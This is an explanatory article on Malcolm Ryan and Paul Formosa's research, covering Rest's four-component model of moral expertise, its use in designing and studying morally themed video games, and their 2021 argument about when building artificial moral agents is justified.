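# Malcolm Ryan's work on moral expertise and its bearing on artificial moral agents

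## What moral expertise and artificial moral agents are

Malcolm Ryan, a games and computing researcher, and Paul Formosa, a philosopher, are both at Macquarie University in Australia. Together they have written about video games as places to practise moral skills and about machines that make moral decisions.

Games with moral themes mostly ask the player to choose between right and wrong, often with the options plainly labelled. In *Focus, Sensitivity, Judgement, Action*, Ryan, Staines and Formosa (2017) object that choosing is only one of the things a morally competent person has to be good at, and ask how a game could exercise the others. Ryan has also worked on the question in machine ethics of whether anyone should build machines that make moral judgements. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the reasons usually given for building such machines are unconvincing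 on closer examination. Formosa and Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines*, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, that there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly, for some contexts and purposes but not others.

The games research is based on the four-component model, a psychological account of moral behaviour, but Formosa and Ryan do not use this model in their 2021 paper. Readers therefore cannot assume that one body of work supports the other without examining the link between them.

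### Artificial moral agents

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without real-time human input. Formosa and Ryan derive this definition from three criteria that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 for artificial agents of any kind. The first is interactivity, which means that the machine takes in information from its surroundings. The second is autonomy in the thin sense common in computer science, which means that the machine follows a complex algorithm in response to those inputs without human control. Autonomy in this sense does not require free will, and for an AMA it means reaching ethical judgements on its own. The third is adaptability, which means that the machine can act on its judgements in complex and novel situations.

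A robot that follows one pre-programmed route or is controlled remotely is not autonomous. A self-driving car that handles many routes is autonomous, but it is a moral agent only if some of the questions it works out are moral. An artificial moral agent (AMA) does not need a body. Formosa and Ryan use "bot" for both robots and software, such as advice programs and conversational agents. They reserve "AMA" for machines that represent ethical considerations in some explicit form, which excludes a cash machine that is simply designed to be reliable.

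### Rest's four components

Moral expertise is moral competence understood as a set of skills that people can learn and practise. The idea developed in reaction to the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose account of moral development long dominated the field. Kohlberg held that deliberate reasoning is central to moral judgement and drives moral growth. Teachers who followed this approach had pupils argue over dilemmas to improve their reasoning about justice. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez (2006), in *Integrative Ethical Education*, reports that dilemma discussion raises scores on tests of moral judgement and that moral judgement helps to predict what people do, but that both effects are small. In 1980 Augusto Blasi pointed out that people often fail to do what they have concluded they ought to do, and by 1983 Kohlberg had conceded that moral behaviour depends on more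 than reasoning about justice.

In the same year James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published the four-component model. It describes four things that have to happen in a person for moral behaviour to come about, one of which is reasoning. Rest broke only partly with Kohlberg. Rest gave up the idea that a theory of judgement could serve as a theory of moral behaviour, but seventeen years later, in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) still presented their account of moral judgement as building on Kohlberg's core assumptions.

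Moral sensitivity is noticing that a situation raises a moral issue and recognising whom it affects and how. It includes reading other people's reactions, identifying the possible actions, and working out how each would affect the people involved. Moral judgement, which some writers call moral reasoning, is deciding which of those actions morality requires. Moral focus is giving moral concerns priority over other aims, such as earning income or protecting one's organisation. Moral action is carrying out the judgement, which takes persistence, courage and the practical skill to find a plan that will work.

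Suppose a manager in a meeting praises a team leader for an analysis that a junior colleague did. If the leader's sensitivity fails, she does not notice that the colleague has lost the credit. If her judgement fails, she notices but decides that a leader's name fairly stands for the whole team's work. If her focus fails, she knows she ought to speak up but lets the praise stand because promotions are next month. If her action fails, she starts to correct the record but gives up when the manager talks over her. The colleague goes without credit in every case, so an observer who saw only the outcome could not tell which component had failed. The remedies differ, however. An ethics lecture might help the leader who reasons badly, but it would not help the one who gives up when interrupted.

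Rest's own list of failures, which Bebeau (2008) relays in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, follows the same pattern, except that under judgement Rest included building "elaborate and internally persuasive arguments" to justify one's actions. A clever person can therefore still fail at judgement. Bebeau also warns against treating the components as steps in a fixed order, because they interact and a person may enter the process through any of them. For example, the team leader might blurt out her colleague's name on impulse and only afterwards see what had been at stake.

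### Whether the components come apart

The example assumes that someone can be strong in one component and weak in another. Some of the evidence comes from dentistry. Muriel Bebeau spent about twenty-five years studying an ethics curriculum for dental students at Minnesota and designing measures of each component. Bebeau also tested 41 practitioners whom a licensing board had sent for ethics instruction, and 38 were deficient in at least one component. In eight cases the board had acted because specialty care fell below a specialist's standard. Those dentists scored acceptably on sensitivity but low on judgement. Others had committed insurance fraud, which Bebeau interpreted as manipulating the system to get patients the care they needed rather than to enrich themselves. The result of 38 out of 41 is hard to interpret without comparable results for dentists in good standing. The uneven profiles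 are better evidence, since Rest's model would lead one to expect them.

Di You made a more direct test in a 2007 doctoral dissertation at Minnesota. Di You and Bebeau later published an article on the question in *Ethics and Education*, listed on Di You's Alvernia University staff page as *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013). According to Bebeau, Di You's dissertation used a random sample of 60 men and 60 women from five cohorts totaling 386 dental students, who had completed a measure of each component during their ethics curriculum.

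| Component | Measure | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| Moral sensitivity | Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test (third year) | Listened to recorded scenes from dental practice, replied in the role of the dentist, then answered questions about how they read the situation |
| Moral judgement | Defining Issues Test (first and fourth years) | Read moral dilemmas and ranked considerations by their importance for solving them |
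| Moral focus | Professional Role Orientation Inventory (first and fourth years) | Answered forty items on their commitment to professional over personal values |
| Moral action | Professional Problem Solving scores (third and fourth years) | Wrote action plans and dialogue for eight cases of difficult dealings with people |

The correlations among these measures ran from .004 to .26. Even at the top of that range, one score accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (Garcia, Bridges and colleagues, 2024) cites You and Bebeau as having found no correlation, which is a little too strong, since the figures Bebeau gives show low correlations.

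Low correlations would be expected if the components of Rest's model were separate abilities, but noisy tests produce them too. One large validation study put the overall internal consistency of the role inventory at .56, which is poor. The action score is limited for a different reason. It comes from written coursework that students could revise for a better grade, and it records what a student thinks would be appropriate to say to a patient, not whether the student would say it. A student could score well and still behave like the team leader who gives up. You's result fits the claim that the components are distinct, and it is evidence against treating a high moral reasoning score as a measure of the others. It does not establish that there are exactly four components, or that Rest divided them correctly.

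Garcia and colleagues brought together fourteen science faculty from several disciplines for ten discussions, over a year, about the values in scientific practice, and interviewed them before and after about cases of research misconduct. The scientists became better at recognising the ethical issues in the cases, but their moral reasoning did not improve. The group was small, but improvement in one component without the other is hard to reconcile with a single underlying moral ability.

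### Components as skills

Rest's components are processes that happen in a person on a given occasion. Narvaez recast them as skills a person can improve. Each component becomes a family of seven skills, twenty-eight in all, and Narvaez and colleagues have suggested three sub-skills for each skill. Sensitivity includes taking the perspective of others and controlling social bias. Judgement includes understanding consequences and reflecting on how a decision went. Focus includes acting responsibly and developing an ethical identity, and action includes resolving conflicts and persevering.

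This account models moral expertise on ordinary expertise, such as that of a chess player or a surgeon. Experts know more than novices and organise their knowledge better. They notice details and opportunities that novices miss, and they work with less effort because long practice has made much of what they do automatic. Narvaez separates skills from traits, since psychologists have found little support for traits that people carry unchanged from one setting to the next. They have found instead that a person behaves similarly in similar situations. On this view, a dentist can be very perceptive with patients but obtuse with the receptionist.

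Rest called the third component moral motivation, and Bebeau still does, but Narvaez calls it ethical focus and Ryan's group calls it moral focus. The most likely reason for the change is that "motivation" suggests a feeling, a wish to be good that one either has or lacks. Narvaez's experts in ethical focus actively regulate themselves so that ethical goals come first, and they cultivate an identity that keeps them committed to those goals. Ryan and colleagues accordingly define moral focus by how committed people are to their moral choices and how far they put moral concerns ahead of other concerns.

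### Fast and slow moral thinking

If expert skill is largely automatic, then much moral behaviour happens without the conscious reasoning that Kohlberg treated as central. Staines, Formosa and Ryan (2017), in *Morality Play*, address this with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into Type 1 processes, which are fast, intuitive and automatic, and Type 2 processes, which are slow, deliberate and effortful. Both produce moral decisions. One sign of Type 1 processing is moral dumbfounding, in which people hold firmly to a moral conviction but cannot give coherent reasons for it. The conviction seems to come before any search for reasons.

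Type 1 processes can be trained. Staines and colleagues say this training can produce schemas, which are organised knowledge that filters what a person perceives and remembers, and scripts, which are routines ready for use in familiar circumstances. Their example is sexist language. A writer who has learned to look out for it may at first have to check each sentence, which is effortful Type 2 work. Later this becomes a Type 1 habit, and the writer simply sees sexist language (a schema) and writes in gender-neutral terms without thinking about it (a script).

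Both types can operate in each of the four components. For example, a person can sense a colleague's embarrassment at once or work it out by deliberately imagining her position. Staines and colleagues argue that a moral expert needs both types. Some situations require immediate action, and they borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" to describe a person who stops to deliberate. But a quick response may also come from a racial stereotype or sexual attraction, and a person needs to reflect slowly on the response against accepted moral standards to notice this.

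The main argument for training Type 1 processes is that attention is limited. Ethical problems often arise while people are busy with something else, and a person without well-developed sensitivity may never consciously register that there is a moral question. Staines and colleagues call this ethical fading, a term they take from Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel. The team leader whose mind is on the agenda is an example. She does not notice that her colleague has a claim to weigh, whereas the leader who thinks of her promotion weighs the claim and ranks it too low. Skill in moral reasoning cannot help the first leader unless she notices the moral question.

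Ryan and colleagues present the four-component model as a description of what ethical expertise consists of and leave aside what morality requires, so the model does not settle what the team leader ought to do. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept it and still disagree about credit and promotions. The model becomes less neutral, however, once someone writes a list of skills or a test. Narvaez drew the twenty-eight skills, which include "valuing traditions and institutions", partly from people with a reputation as moral exemplars, such as Martin Luther King, and partly from lists of virtues. The Defining Issues Test gives higher marks to people who prefer arguments from moral ideals to arguments from personal interest. Most people would endorse that preference, but it is still a moral preference, and anyone who grades performance on the four components has to rely on one.

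## How the games research uses the four components

Dan Staines applied Rest's model to video games before Ryan wrote about it. In his solo chapter *Videogames and Moral Pedagogy* (2010), Staines examined three commercial role-playing games, *Ultima IV*, *Fallout 3* and *Mass Effect*, to show how the four components could serve as a blueprint for a game's moral content. Ryan, Staines and Formosa then developed the idea together in a conference paper on "four lenses" for game design (2016), its journal version *Focus, Sensitivity, Judgement, Action* (2017), a study of the game *Papers, Please* (2016), and *Morality Play*, which appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2019. *Morality Play* is the only one of these works that Formosa and Ryan cite in *Making Moral Machines*.

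These papers object that games neglect every component except judgement, but many games don't test judgement very hard either. Ryan and colleagues distinguish moral dilemmas, in which several options seem morally justified, from moral temptations, in which one option is clearly right but another offers a greater reward. A temptation leaves the player little to work out, so it mainly tests moral focus, or whether the player puts morality ahead of the reward.

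### A design question for each component

A "lens", a term from the game designer Jesse Schell, is a set of questions for looking at a design from one angle. Ryan and colleagues wrote a lens for each component, as prompts for designers and critics rather than rules that every game should follow.

For moral focus, the designer asks why morality matters in the game and what would lead players to treat a moral decision as a moral one, not just as a move towards winning. Many players have learned from other games that nothing they do in a game counts morally. One remedy is to give the player a role with obligations. In *Spec Ops: The Line*, the player is a US officer with duties to his squad and to civilians, and nobody needs to explain why he should not shoot unarmed people. In *Grand Theft Auto III*, the player is a career criminal, violent crime is fun and profitable, and the harm to victims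 is mostly not shown.

Ryan and colleagues also advise against morality meters, which add points for good acts and subtract them for evil ones. In *Fallout 3* the player gains points for killing violent raiders and loses them for stealing medical supplies. But a raider might be asleep and unarmed, and the supplies might be for someone with a life-threatening injury. When rewards depend on the points, players have a reason to guess what the developers approve of instead of deciding for themselves.

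To engage moral sensitivity, a designer must decide whether to signpost moral content or leave players to notice it. In *Deus Ex* the player, a counter-terrorism agent, can overhear a pimp threatening a prostitute in an alley. No message invites the player to step in, and stepping in uses the same controls as the rest of the game. *Mass Effect 2* confines moral dilemmas to cinematic scenes. In some of these an icon appears, blue for a compassionate act or red for a ruthless one, and the player has a few seconds to press a button without knowing what the character will do. Ryan and colleagues argue that this tests reflexes more than moral perception. Without signposts, however, some players will miss the moral issue and feel cheated by the consequences.

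For moral judgement, the designer asks which values conflict and what complicates the choice. In one *Fallout 3* quest, a sentient tree named Harold begs the player to kill him. His seeds have turned part of a wasteland green, and the community living there would suffer if he died. The player can also speed up his growth to benefit the wider world, or slow it to keep the community hidden. Ryan and colleagues consider this an excellent dilemma, but the player can walk away and never think about it again. They recommend a series of related problems, so that players have to explain their decisions and can improve on them.

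For moral action, what matters is whether the player has to do more than choose. When the player picks "rescue her" from a menu, the choice is enough. In *This War of Mine*, however, the player looks after a few civilians in a besieged city and sends one out each night to scavenge. If the scavenger comes across a soldier harassing a woman, rescuing her takes skill, risks the scavenger's life and will probably mean going home with nothing.

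### Four levels of learning

The lenses help a designer see which skills a game exercises, but a training game also needs a way to develop those skills. Staines and colleagues take their method from Narvaez's programme of moral education, which has four levels. A student learning to analyse ethical problems first picks them out in news and other media (identification). The student then studies examples of conflicting values (elaboration), practises on dilemmas from readings (procedural), and finally keeps a journal and writes reports for others to criticise (execution).

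*Morality Play* turns these levels into stages of a game. The table lists what the player encounters at each stage. The entries for execution come from *Papers, Please*, the game the paper uses as an example.

| Level | Moral focus | Moral sensitivity | Moral judgement | Moral action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A role with moral authority, such as a father | Explicit cues and instruction | Simple problems with obvious answers | Some effort, with no lasting cost for failure |
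| Elaboration | Moral goals set by a mentor, with praise as the reward | Fewer and fainter cues, some only after the choice | Temptations that illustrate basic principles | Tasks in several steps, with costly failure possible |
| Procedural | The player's own moral standards | No cues, and other characters who see things differently | Dilemmas, such as loyalty to a friend against fairness to a stranger | Perseverance, courage and leadership |
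| Execution | Moral concerns that compete with money and time | Moral cases hidden among routine ones | Several values in conflict, with no clear policy | Persistence and skill under pressure |

*Fallout 3* illustrates the first two levels. The player begins in an underground vault, where an early choice concerns a bully and a sweet roll, and then leaves for a wasteland where choices can affect whole communities. *The Walking Dead*, a story about survivors of a zombie outbreak, reaches the third level. In one scene the player has to get Kenny, who is upset about his son, to stop a speeding train. To do this without force, the player has to choose a series of replies carefully.

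The levels also move players between slow and fast thinking. Designers begin with explicit instruction, and practice turns much of it into Type 1 habits. At the fourth level, they introduce cases where the habitual response is wrong, so players have to stop and reason about what they have been doing. Staines and colleagues use the levels to grade the tasks and the amount of help, but do not offer them as a scale for measuring people. The commercial games are only illustrations, since nobody designed them as moral training.

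### *Papers, Please*

Staines and colleagues recommend building a game around a "moral toy", a simulation of some morally significant part of life. The designer leaves moral concepts out of the rules and lets moral problems emerge from ordinary actions. They compare this with an economics game, where supply and demand should emerge from trades among many simulated people rather than from a rule that imposes the result.

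*Papers, Please*, which Lucas Pope released in 2013, works in this way. The player is a border inspector in Arstotzka, a fictional repressive state, and decides whom to admit, turn away or detain. Most days have a fixed time limit, and the inspector earns $5 for each traveller he processes correctly. After two mistakes he starts paying fines. Rent, food and heating cost $50 a night at first, so he needs ten correct decisions a day to pay for all three. Without food or heating, his family falls ill and may die. The rules about documents also change and grow more complex.

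Under this pressure the player learns to check documents quickly and almost automatically, and may stop listening to the travellers. Formosa, Ryan and Staines (2016), in *Papers, Please and the Systemic Approach to Engaging Ethical Expertise in Videogames*, describe how the travellers' stories become repetitive as time and money run short, until the player pays attention to the papers instead of the people. Pope intended this effect, and told the researchers he wanted to show how good people can become "uncaring cogs".

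The player gets no prompt when a routine task becomes a moral matter. After a terrorist attack, the inspector gets an X-ray scanner for finding weapons and contraband. He can soon also use it on travellers whose faces do not seem to match the sex on their passports. If the scan contradicts the passport, he pays a penalty for letting the traveller in. The scans show travellers naked, and the player has to recognise that this invades their privacy.

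A hard case requires all four components. Suppose a man arrives with invalid papers and will die without surgery that he cannot get in his own country. The player needs sensitivity to take in his plea while searching documents for errors, and moral focus because admitting him may cost money that the inspector's family needs. Judgement is difficult because three or four hundred travellers pass through in a full game. Some in equal need never tell their stories, the inspector cannot find out who is lying, and he cannot afford to admit everyone with a good reason. Moral action takes persistence, because the player has to process other travellers quickly and accurately to pay for acts of mercy.

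Formosa, Ryan and Staines call this approach systemic, because the moral problems arise mainly from the game's rules. In a scripted game such as *The Walking Dead*, writers compose the choices and the characters' reactions. Scripts allow fuller characters, who give players a reason to care, but a menu of options tends to show players that they face a moral choice and what the possible answers are. A systemic game can require more sensitivity and persistence, but with a greater risk of ethical fading. One player who set a speed record for *Papers, Please* said he generally admitted or refused people based on what let him process the most in a day.

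The analysis deliberately assumes a player who reflects on what the game means, and it illustrates the moral themes with reviews, forum comments and Pope's own statements. It is good evidence of what the game can require of such a player, but it cannot show how many players respond that way or whether they become better at making moral decisions.

### Whether the skills carry over to real life

Staines and colleagues argue that players who master moral skills in a game will improve their moral capacities outside it, but they say this still needs empirical verification. They do not expect one game to produce robust expertise, and they think players may need institutional support to apply what they learn.

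The standard psychological tests would be of limited help in checking the claim. *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research*, by Ryan, Formosa and colleagues, describes twenty that games researchers might use. They classify ten as mainly concerning judgement, seven focus, three sensitivity and none action. Researchers who relied on these tests would therefore repeat the imbalance that Ryan's group criticises in games. The paper also calls it extremely unlikely that a single session of play would have a lasting effect on moral development, which changes over years or decades if it changes at all.

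### Testing morality meters

Ryan, Formosa and several colleagues built *The Great Fire* to study a narrower question: how a morality meter affects players' choices in the game. It is a text-based story set in small-town Australia in the 1940s. A vengeful psychopath called Harry forces the player's character, a cinema usher called Frankie, to make life-or-death decisions.

The game has eight major choices. The first is for practice, and each of the other seven moves the meter 15 points towards Good or Evil. They include stealing a wallet, kicking a harmless dog, calling a coin toss, and shooting Harry after his capture. Two are versions of the trolley problem, in which the player can cause one death to prevent three. In one version the player pulls a lever, and in the other the player kicks a chair from under a man with a noose around his neck.

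For *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (2021), Formosa, Ryan and colleagues interviewed 25 university students in 13 groups, six of which had only one member. Twelve had played with an intuitive meter, which scored the options most people find right as Good. The other thirteen had played with a counter-intuitive meter, which reversed the scores, so that kicking the dog earned 15 points for Good. The researchers sorted the students' remarks about the meter by theme.

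| How students treated the meter | Share of coded remarks |
|---|---|
| As a score to raise or lower | 31.7% |
| With indifference | 24.3% |
| By rejecting its verdicts | 22.8% |
| As a moral guide | 21.3% |

These are shares of remarks, not students, and one student could express several attitudes. One player with 75 points recalled reaching the man in the noose and thinking that sparing him would bring the total to 90. Another said the meter was a reminder of what was right and had prevented a more reckless decision. Moral focus is meant to capture this difference between thinking about points and thinking about morality. Remarks like the second player's were more common with the intuitive meter. The lenses paper was therefore partly right to warn about point-chasing, but some players also used the meter to reflect.

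Formosa and colleagues also report quantitative results from the project. Among 89 players, those with the intuitive meter made more intuitive choices overall than those with the reversed one. A separate group of 42 students played without a meter, and most of them chose the intuitive option in every case except that of the man in the noose, where they split evenly.

Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games*, compared three versions of a game's morality meter with no meter. Players generally ignored the meter when the right choice was straightforward, but it could sway them when the choice was ambiguous. A meter that praised intuitively immoral acts had less influence than one that broadly matched players' own moral views.

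In *Good vs evil* (Thwaites, 2023), an article for Macquarie University, Ryan says that labelling theft as good did not change how people responded, although about 10 per cent will always choose to steal. The article also reports that about 10 per cent of players "will do anything to win", which is a broader claim than Ryan's figure supports, because his figure concerns only stealing money in a game.

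The experiments with *The Great Fire* provide evidence about two of the four components, judgement and focus, but very little about the other two, sensitivity and action. Each major choice appears on its own screen with two labelled options, so the player does not have to notice that a choice exists. Carrying out the choice takes only a click.

### Building a game for cybersecurity students

Ryan and Formosa also worked on a game meant for teaching. Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Serious Game for Cybersecurity Ethics Training*, describe the first prototype of *Prescott & Krueger*, a game for information technology students. The player is Alex, a lead security analyst who manages a small team at a fictional firm and answers to senior managers. The students are supposed to learn five ethical principles:

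- **Beneficence:** technology should improve people's lives.
- **Non-maleficence:** it should not harm them.
- **Autonomy:** people should make their own choices about how they use it.
- **Justice:** it should promote fairness and equality.
- **Explicability:** people should be able to understand it and hold someone accountable for it.

The designers used the four components to turn a broad aim into seven learning goals. The goal for focus was for students to keep moral questions in mind despite distractions, so the player receives important messages mixed with trivial ones. For sensitivity, students should recognise the five principles in a real problem and understand the views of the people it affects. For judgement, they should decide with limited time and staff, reconsider as new information arrives, and stay consistent from one case to the next. For action, they should find ways to carry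 out a decision instead of seeing it happen as soon as they choose it.

In the 30-minute prototype, attackers flood a client's website with traffic to knock it offline. Colleagues disagree about what to do. The attack gets worse over time, every discussion takes time, and an employee assigned to one task is not available for another. EthBot, an automated adviser, points out which principles are at stake. The designers planned to withdraw this help gradually, as in the four levels of learning. After a major decision, the player writes a report with ethical arguments for and against it.

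The moral toy proved much harder to build, for two reasons. One was that the designers wanted it to cover attacks on websites, ransom demands, authorised break-ins to test security, and the everyday running of computer systems. Each depends on different technical and social systems, and simulating them all was far beyond the project's resources.

The other reason would have applied even to a single topic. Students learning the principles need other characters to comment on the ethics of what they do. A writer can prepare a comment on each of three options, but not on every strategy a player could build from many small technical actions. A character would have to interpret the player's strategy and see its moral significance, which Ryan and colleagues thought would take advanced artificial intelligence. They were writing in 2022, before capable chatbots became widely available.

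The team settled for a simple simulation of office management with largely scripted choices, which let them include more kinds of ethical problem but limited the player's strategies. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty affects moral games in general. They argue that morality is an interpretation people place on other activities, such as medicine or cybersecurity, so the designer has to model the activity as well as the ethics. A detailed model lets players become absorbed in technical problems, which is necessary for practising resistance to ethical fading, but it makes moral feedback hard to provide. A simple model makes feedback easy, but the moral choices become too obvious. The 2022 paper reports the designers' experience and has no results on what students learned.

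### Characters with different ethical priorities

Each character in *Prescott & Krueger* has a "moral compass" that ranks the five principles differently. A character's morale can rise when the player's decision fits that character's priorities and fall when it goes against them. Morale affects how the story turns out. A player who overrides a client's wishes, for example, might lose the goodwill of a colleague who cares most about autonomy. The designers want players to consider other points of view even when they decide against them.

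This works as a lesson in moral sensitivity only if players can tell what each character cares about. When Ryan and colleagues described the game, they had only begun testing the prototype with outside players, so they could not yet say whether players notice these differences.

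## What the 2021 paper says artificial moral agents must be able to do

An artificial moral agent (AMA) makes moral decisions itself, unlike EthBot in the cybersecurity game, which points out the principles at stake and leaves the decision to the player. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan set out what a machine would need to make such decisions, and when people would have good reason to let it.

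### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

They begin with a scale that the philosopher James Moor set out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Level | Kind of agent | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethical impact agent | Its operation has good or bad effects on people | A kettle that can burn someone's hand |
| 2 | Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safe or reliable behaviour, without any representation of ethics | A cash machine that dispenses the right amount |
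| 3 | Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and acts on them | A car that works out which way to steer in an unavoidable crash |
| 4 | Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human |

Formosa and Ryan use the example of a kettle, whereas Moor used a digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time. A kettle with a circuit-breaker moves up to Level 2 because its designers have made it safe.

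Formosa and Ryan limit the term "AMA" to Levels 3 and 4 because nobody disputes that machines should be safe and reliable. They read their opponents, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, as recommending that people build nothing above Level 2. If Level 2 machines counted as AMAs, both sides would favour AMAs. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), who also replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, use the term more broadly to include implicitly ethical machines.

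The paper is mostly about Level 3, since it is unclear whether a machine could ever be conscious. Formosa and Ryan divide this level by the range of situations an agent can handle. A Level 3a agent handles moral problems in one domain. Their examples include the Ethical Governor, a system for military robots that deals with the rules of war but could not advise a doctor about a patient's privacy. A Level 3b agent could act morally in almost any situation, including ones its designers never foresaw, so it would do everything a Level 4 agent does but would not be conscious. Many machines could fall between 3a and 3b.

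Moor expected more of an explicit ethical agent than Level 3a requires. His explicit agents deal with a variety of situations and find reasonable solutions when principles conflict. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) gives a reason to doubt that success in one domain will lead to success in all. People learn from moral examples against the background of a shared way of life, and a machine without that background may draw the wrong general lesson from them. Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence but may manage in restricted areas of public morality.

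A machine at a higher level of Moor's scale can be less predictable. Formosa and Ryan compare an ordinary bomb, which explodes unless it malfunctions, with a weapon that has ethical constraints and might not explode if it detects a child. The second weapon is harder to predict because more depends on its judgement. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* therefore extends the scale with a matrix that also includes complexity, autonomy and predictability.

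### What a Level 3 agent needs

Moor compares an explicit ethical agent to a chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good move. Formosa and Ryan's requirements follow the same pattern. The machine must represent both the morally significant context and ethical rules, norms or virtues, use these representations to judge what would be morally good to do, and act on that judgement.

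Engineers could supply the ethics in several ways. A top-down design starts from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, while a bottom-up design learns from many examples of right and wrong, perhaps labelled by experts. Hybrid designs combine the two. The military robot system, for instance, uses the rules of war as fixed constraints and has a further module that can tighten them based on the results of the system's actions.

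Formosa and Ryan's simplest example is a self-driving car that must hit either three pedestrians in the left lane or one in the right. The car represents the context by counting the people in each lane, and its ethical rule is to maximise total happiness. It calculates that hitting one person will reduce happiness less than hitting three, so it swerves right. Formosa and Ryan accept this car as a very simple Level 3a agent because it represents ethics explicitly and adjusts its response to each new situation. They thought engineers could probably build a crude version already, but they treat whether anyone should build it as a separate question.

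A car with the bare instruction "steer towards the lower number" would swerve in the same way, but it would be a Level 2 machine. The cars differ in how they decide, which an observer would see only if the problem changed. If engineers supplied an estimate of the danger to passengers, the Level 3a car could add it to its calculation, but the Level 2 car could not use it. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that the line between implicit and explicit agents will be unclear in marginal cases, and their own example is close to that line. The engineers have already decided that only happiness matters and that every pedestrian counts equally, so the car does little more than count. The example supports their claim that a Level 3a agent is possible, but it is weak evidence that such agents could judge well.

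Formosa and Ryan do not require an AMA to feel anything. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that emotions are important in human decisions, so an unemotional machine might decide badly. Formosa and Ryan reply that emotions help people notice and care about the right things but also mislead them, and that a machine might decide as well by other means. They add that programmers may be able to give it functional equivalents of emotions. For example, a machine with the equivalent of guilt could, without feeling remorse, become more cautious after causing harm. Moor similarly suggests that a robot could have an equivalent of empathy by using a database of human needs and of the behaviour that reveals them.

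These proposals are plausible for effects that engineers can specify in advance, such as becoming more cautious. An equivalent of empathy would be harder to specify, since people use empathy to discover needs that nobody has listed.

### When a safe machine is not enough

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) question the need for moral machines to prevent harm. They argue that engineers who want to prevent injuries should make machines safe and stop calling them moral. For example, lift doors have sensors so that they do not close on people, and lawn mowers have guards over their blades.

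Formosa and Ryan agree about lifts and toasters but describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- **Failure to rescue:** a safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull out someone who has fallen in.
- **Conflicts between people's safety:** a robotic triage nurse may have more patients than medicine, and has to decide whom to treat.
- **Safety against another value:** the safest course may override someone's autonomy, as when a patient refuses medicine.

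Such a case calls for an AMA only if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate. A car that has to brake in an emergency cannot wait for instructions. But Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, can pass its findings to the operator, who decides what to do. Formosa and Ryan say Corti is therefore not a Level 3a agent. They also think people may want to keep control of weapons designed to kill.

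The river case is the least convincing of the three. Engineers could program a robot to pull out anyone who falls in, much as they fit a sensor to a lift door, and it would still be a Level 2 machine. It would need moral judgement only if the rescue put someone else at risk or conflicted with another value, and the other two kinds of case already cover those situations.

The further condition is also loose. Lack of time is a clear reason for leaving a human out, but "too inefficient" could cover a hospital's wish to employ fewer nurses. Formosa and Ryan say a full account of when to leave humans out is still to be worked out.

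Opponents of Formosa and Ryan also suggest making machines more capable. In experiments by the roboticist Alan Winfield, a virtual guard robot tried to stop other characters from falling into a hole but could not save them all. Critics said the robot needed better abilities rather than better ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that better abilities make such conflicts rarer but cannot eliminate them.

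The other suggestion is to restrict where machines operate, which Robbins calls envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it cannot hit anyone. The equivalent for self-driving cars would be zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car could still break down in front of another, and that people elsewhere would still be exposed to more dangerous human drivers. The second point depends on self-driving cars being safer than human drivers, which is an empirical question about driving, not an ethical one.

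### The wider debate and moral deskilling

Formosa and Ryan answer nine objections to AMAs and defend seven reasons for building them. The objections include that people disagree about ethics and that nobody would be fully responsible for the harm a machine does. They reply that people also have to act despite moral disagreement, and that the law could make manufacturers or owners liable. Their reasons for building AMAs include that a car could weigh moral considerations in the split second in which a driver reacts by instinct, and that trying to build such machines can teach people about ethics. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), reviewed ten recent papers and found that only Formosa and Ryan openly advocated developing the technology. Two papers opposed it and seven were neutral. A single reviewer chose the papers, partly by following citations, so these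 numbers do not measure opinion in the field.

One of the nine objections, moral deskilling, relates to the games research. It is the weakening of people's moral skills when machines take over the tasks that exercise them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this worry in 2015, and Formosa and Ryan take it seriously, especially for robots that care for children or elderly people. They point out that a single AMA in a laboratory would not cause this, but widespread AMAs could if people left much of their moral work to them. They see this as a reason to choose carefully which tasks to hand over, and how often. But they think that if machines became much better than people at certain decisions, it would be perverse for people to keep making worse ones just to stay in practice.

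Formosa and Ryan also argue that people would have other ways to practise. People would still have relationships and decide how to live, and they could consult AMAs as advisers while making the final decision themselves. They could also read literature, play video games and try out moral problems in virtual environments, where mistakes do no real harm. Formosa and Ryan cite *Morality Play* for this last suggestion.

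### What connects the paper to the games research

Formosa and Ryan cite *Morality Play* when discussing the skills of people, not machines. They never name the four-component model, and their reference list has nothing by Rest or Narvaez.

The wording overlaps in one place. The abstract of the 2021 paper describes "moral machines equipped with moral skills", and Formosa had used "moral skills" for the model's four components in an article for Macquarie University, *Video games could make us better people* (Maguire, 2018). The phrase is too common to show that Formosa and Ryan had the model in mind when they wrote about machines.

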